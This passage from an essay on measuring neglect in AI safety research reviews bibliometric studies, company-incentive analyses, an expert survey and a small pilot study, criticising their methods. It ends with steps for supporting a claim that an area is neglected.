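Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI's current and near-term effects on working conditions and the environment feature much more prominently in ethics papers than in safety papers. Both subjects could therefore look neglected on a map of safety research alone.

Azmi and colleagues also identify a geographic gap. African countries account for about 2% of their records (roughly 12 papers) and Latin American countries for about 1% (roughly six). This is a different kind of neglect because it concerns who does the research rather than its topic. Location doesn't determine what researchers study, and someone in London can study how AI affects Kenya.

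Azmi and colleagues' maps exaggerate the gap, because a country needed at least three papers to appear on the map of international collaboration. If the 12 African papers came from six countries with two each, the continent would be missing from that map. Azmi and colleagues also describe Southeast Asia's contribution as negligible, although their own table lists 17 papers from Singapore, one fewer than from France.

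Researchers in these regions do work on AI safety. A Brookings webinar (2025) featured contributors to an AI safety project representing Africa, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Latin America, but a handful of speakers cannot show how many others there are. American organisations also lead in ETO's much larger corpus, so the geographic concentration does not come only from Azmi and colleagues' search phrase. Comparing Africa's 2% with its share of all AI papers in Scopus would help show whether the gap is specific to AI safety. If that share were also about 2%, the gap would come from AI research as a whole or from the database's coverage.

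### What do AI companies leave to others?

An area can be neglected by companies without being neglected by everyone. Delaney and colleagues studied company research so that governments and philanthropists could avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. Of the 80 papers in their study, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability.

They also asked whether companies had reasons to do more in each area, such as a better reputation, compliance with regulation or more useful products. They concluded that three areas with few papers would probably not attract many more: model organisms, multi-agent safety, and safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start. For example, a company that uses a model organism to demonstrate a danger in its own technology could face new regulation or be more easily found negligent in court. The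 argument from incentives is better than the count alone because it gives a reason for the gap to last.

The counts are doubtful. The search included a paper only if a company's website linked to it, or if it was on arXiv with certain keywords in its title and a first author at the company. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low. The search missed Melting Pot, a set of tests DeepMind had published for how AI systems behave in groups.

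The study also missed papers in large categories. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability research from the period. One of the study's authors replied that most of the missing papers matched neither search rule.

Even a correct count of company papers can be a poor measure of the total effort in an area. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, partly because they left out work on removing personal data. Yet more than a thousand teams entered Google DeepMind's competition on unlearning. Safety by design also had only two papers, but a British government agency was putting £59 million into one branch of it.

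In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in research on AI systems that people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025, and searched the titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

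| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classified as safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these areas make up only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect them. But the 4% depends on a narrow list of keywords. The medical keywords were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper about a chatbot that misdiagnoses patients. The keywords also brought in papers that have little to do with risk, since only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability.

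The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, because the same keywords applied to both. Universities published 2.3 papers overall for every company paper, but about six for every company paper on medicine and misinformation, which suggests a real difference in priorities. Accuracy is an exception, since companies devoted about twice the share of their papers to it that universities did.

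Some of the difference may still come from the corpus. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, and those tests can cover risks such as persuasion. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website. But they argue convincingly that outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, because companies keep most of the records of how people use their systems.

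### How much work does a problem need?

The most direct way to estimate need is to ask people who know the subject. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research and asked specialists to rate those they knew, from 1 to 5, on two questions:

- Importance: would solving the area's main problems significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or causes more than $10 billion in damage?
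- Tractability: would an extra $10 million over two years bring significant, measurable progress?

They then multiplied the two averages to score each area. Tests of whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, with 20.2, and control came fifteenth, with 17. Every area of multi-agent research was in the top 30. Among the small subfields at the conferences, multi-agent safety therefore has one of the stronger cases for being considered neglected, especially as Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to have little reason to pursue it.

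But a large subfield can also need more work. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored 17.5, slightly above control, even though interpretability has 73 times as many conference papers as control.

The ranking is fragile because so few people rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. All three people who rated the top area, predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, gave it a 5 for importance. If one of them had given it a 2, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to 17, tying it with control at the bottom of the top 15.

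The survey also dropped 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them. A neglected area is likely to have few specialists, so dropping these areas may have removed some of those most relevant to the question of neglect. Many of the people invited had written a key paper in one of the areas, and people may overrate their own subject. The survey did not cover governance.

O'Brien and colleagues go further and call tests for dangerous capabilities underfunded relative to their importance. The survey did not measure current spending, so its ratings cannot show that these tests are underfunded. There is more direct evidence in the obstacles respondents named: five of the 31 who favoured such work said the main one was a lack of money for talented researchers.

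Whether an area looks neglected also depends on how need is measured. If need is defined by deaths and economic damage, AI welfare will hardly count as neglected, however few papers study it. Strauss and colleagues even treat companies' interest in model consciousness as part of a turn away from more immediate problems. *Regulating AI* (2026) measures need by lawmakers' concerns, comparing how often each risk appears in US state committee reports and in a collection of research on AI risks. This can reveal a mismatch, but lawmakers may worry about the wrong risks or be unaware of dangers that researchers know about.

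### None out of ten

Some claims of neglect are about a missing practice and rest on a small sample. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of 10 alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

The Wilson interval shows how much one can infer from this. It includes every true share p that is close enough to the share in the sample, where "close enough" for a 95% interval means

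|share in sample − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

and n is the number of papers. If the share in the sample is zero, squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ 3.842 / (n + 3.842).

For 10 papers, the upper bound is 3.842 / 13.842, or 27.8%. More than a quarter of alignment papers could therefore include independent checks even though the sample contained none. If the same share applied to the 2,328 conference papers, almost 650 would include them, nearly as many as there are on interpretability. Navaie considers the bound low enough to show that the practice cannot be common, but that depends on what counts as common.

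The full study will have at least 30 papers. If none of 30 had an independent check, the upper bound on the share of papers with one would be 11.4%. It would take 73 papers, all without a check, to bring that bound below 5%.

A larger sample would not fix every problem. The interval assumes that the papers are a random sample and that the coding is correct, but Navaie coded the pilot alone. More importantly, other researchers usually replicate a result after it comes out, so the original paper cannot cite the replication. A fairer test would also search later papers for attempts to check each claim.

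### How to support a claim of neglect

Someone who suspects that an area is neglected could check it like this:

1. **Count the work in several kinds of source.** These should include conferences, preprints, forums, company sites and journals in other disciplines. If the area is scarce in only one of them, the claim should be limited to that source. A timeline is a poor substitute, since *A genealogy of AI safety* warns that a lack of recent events on its own timeline does not mean that a research direction has died.
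2. **Search by synonyms.** For control, these could include "untrusted models" and "monitoring", and for governance, "responsible AI". Each new name may suggest others, so it makes sense to continue until they bring in hardly any new papers.
3. **Read papers from neighbouring categories.** If someone read a random 30 of the 286 red-teaming papers and found no model organisms, the rest could still contain about 30, six times the number in the model organisms category. Reading also shows whether the work is any good, which, as Stein-Perlman points out, a count of papers misses.
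4. **Look at money and staff.** A new programme may have large grants and dozens of researchers before it publishes anything. Acknowledgments help a little. In the conference survey, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, while the next most common philanthropic funder had 10. Staff time is harder to find. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* calls for a public database of how many people work on each approach and for how long, because its author could not find one.
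5. **Ask experts how much more work the problem needs.** The group should include people from outside the area, who have less reason to favour it. They should see the figures for current papers, money and staff, since an important problem may already have enough people working on it. They should also say whether more money would help, because an area may have few papers simply because nobody knows how to make progress.
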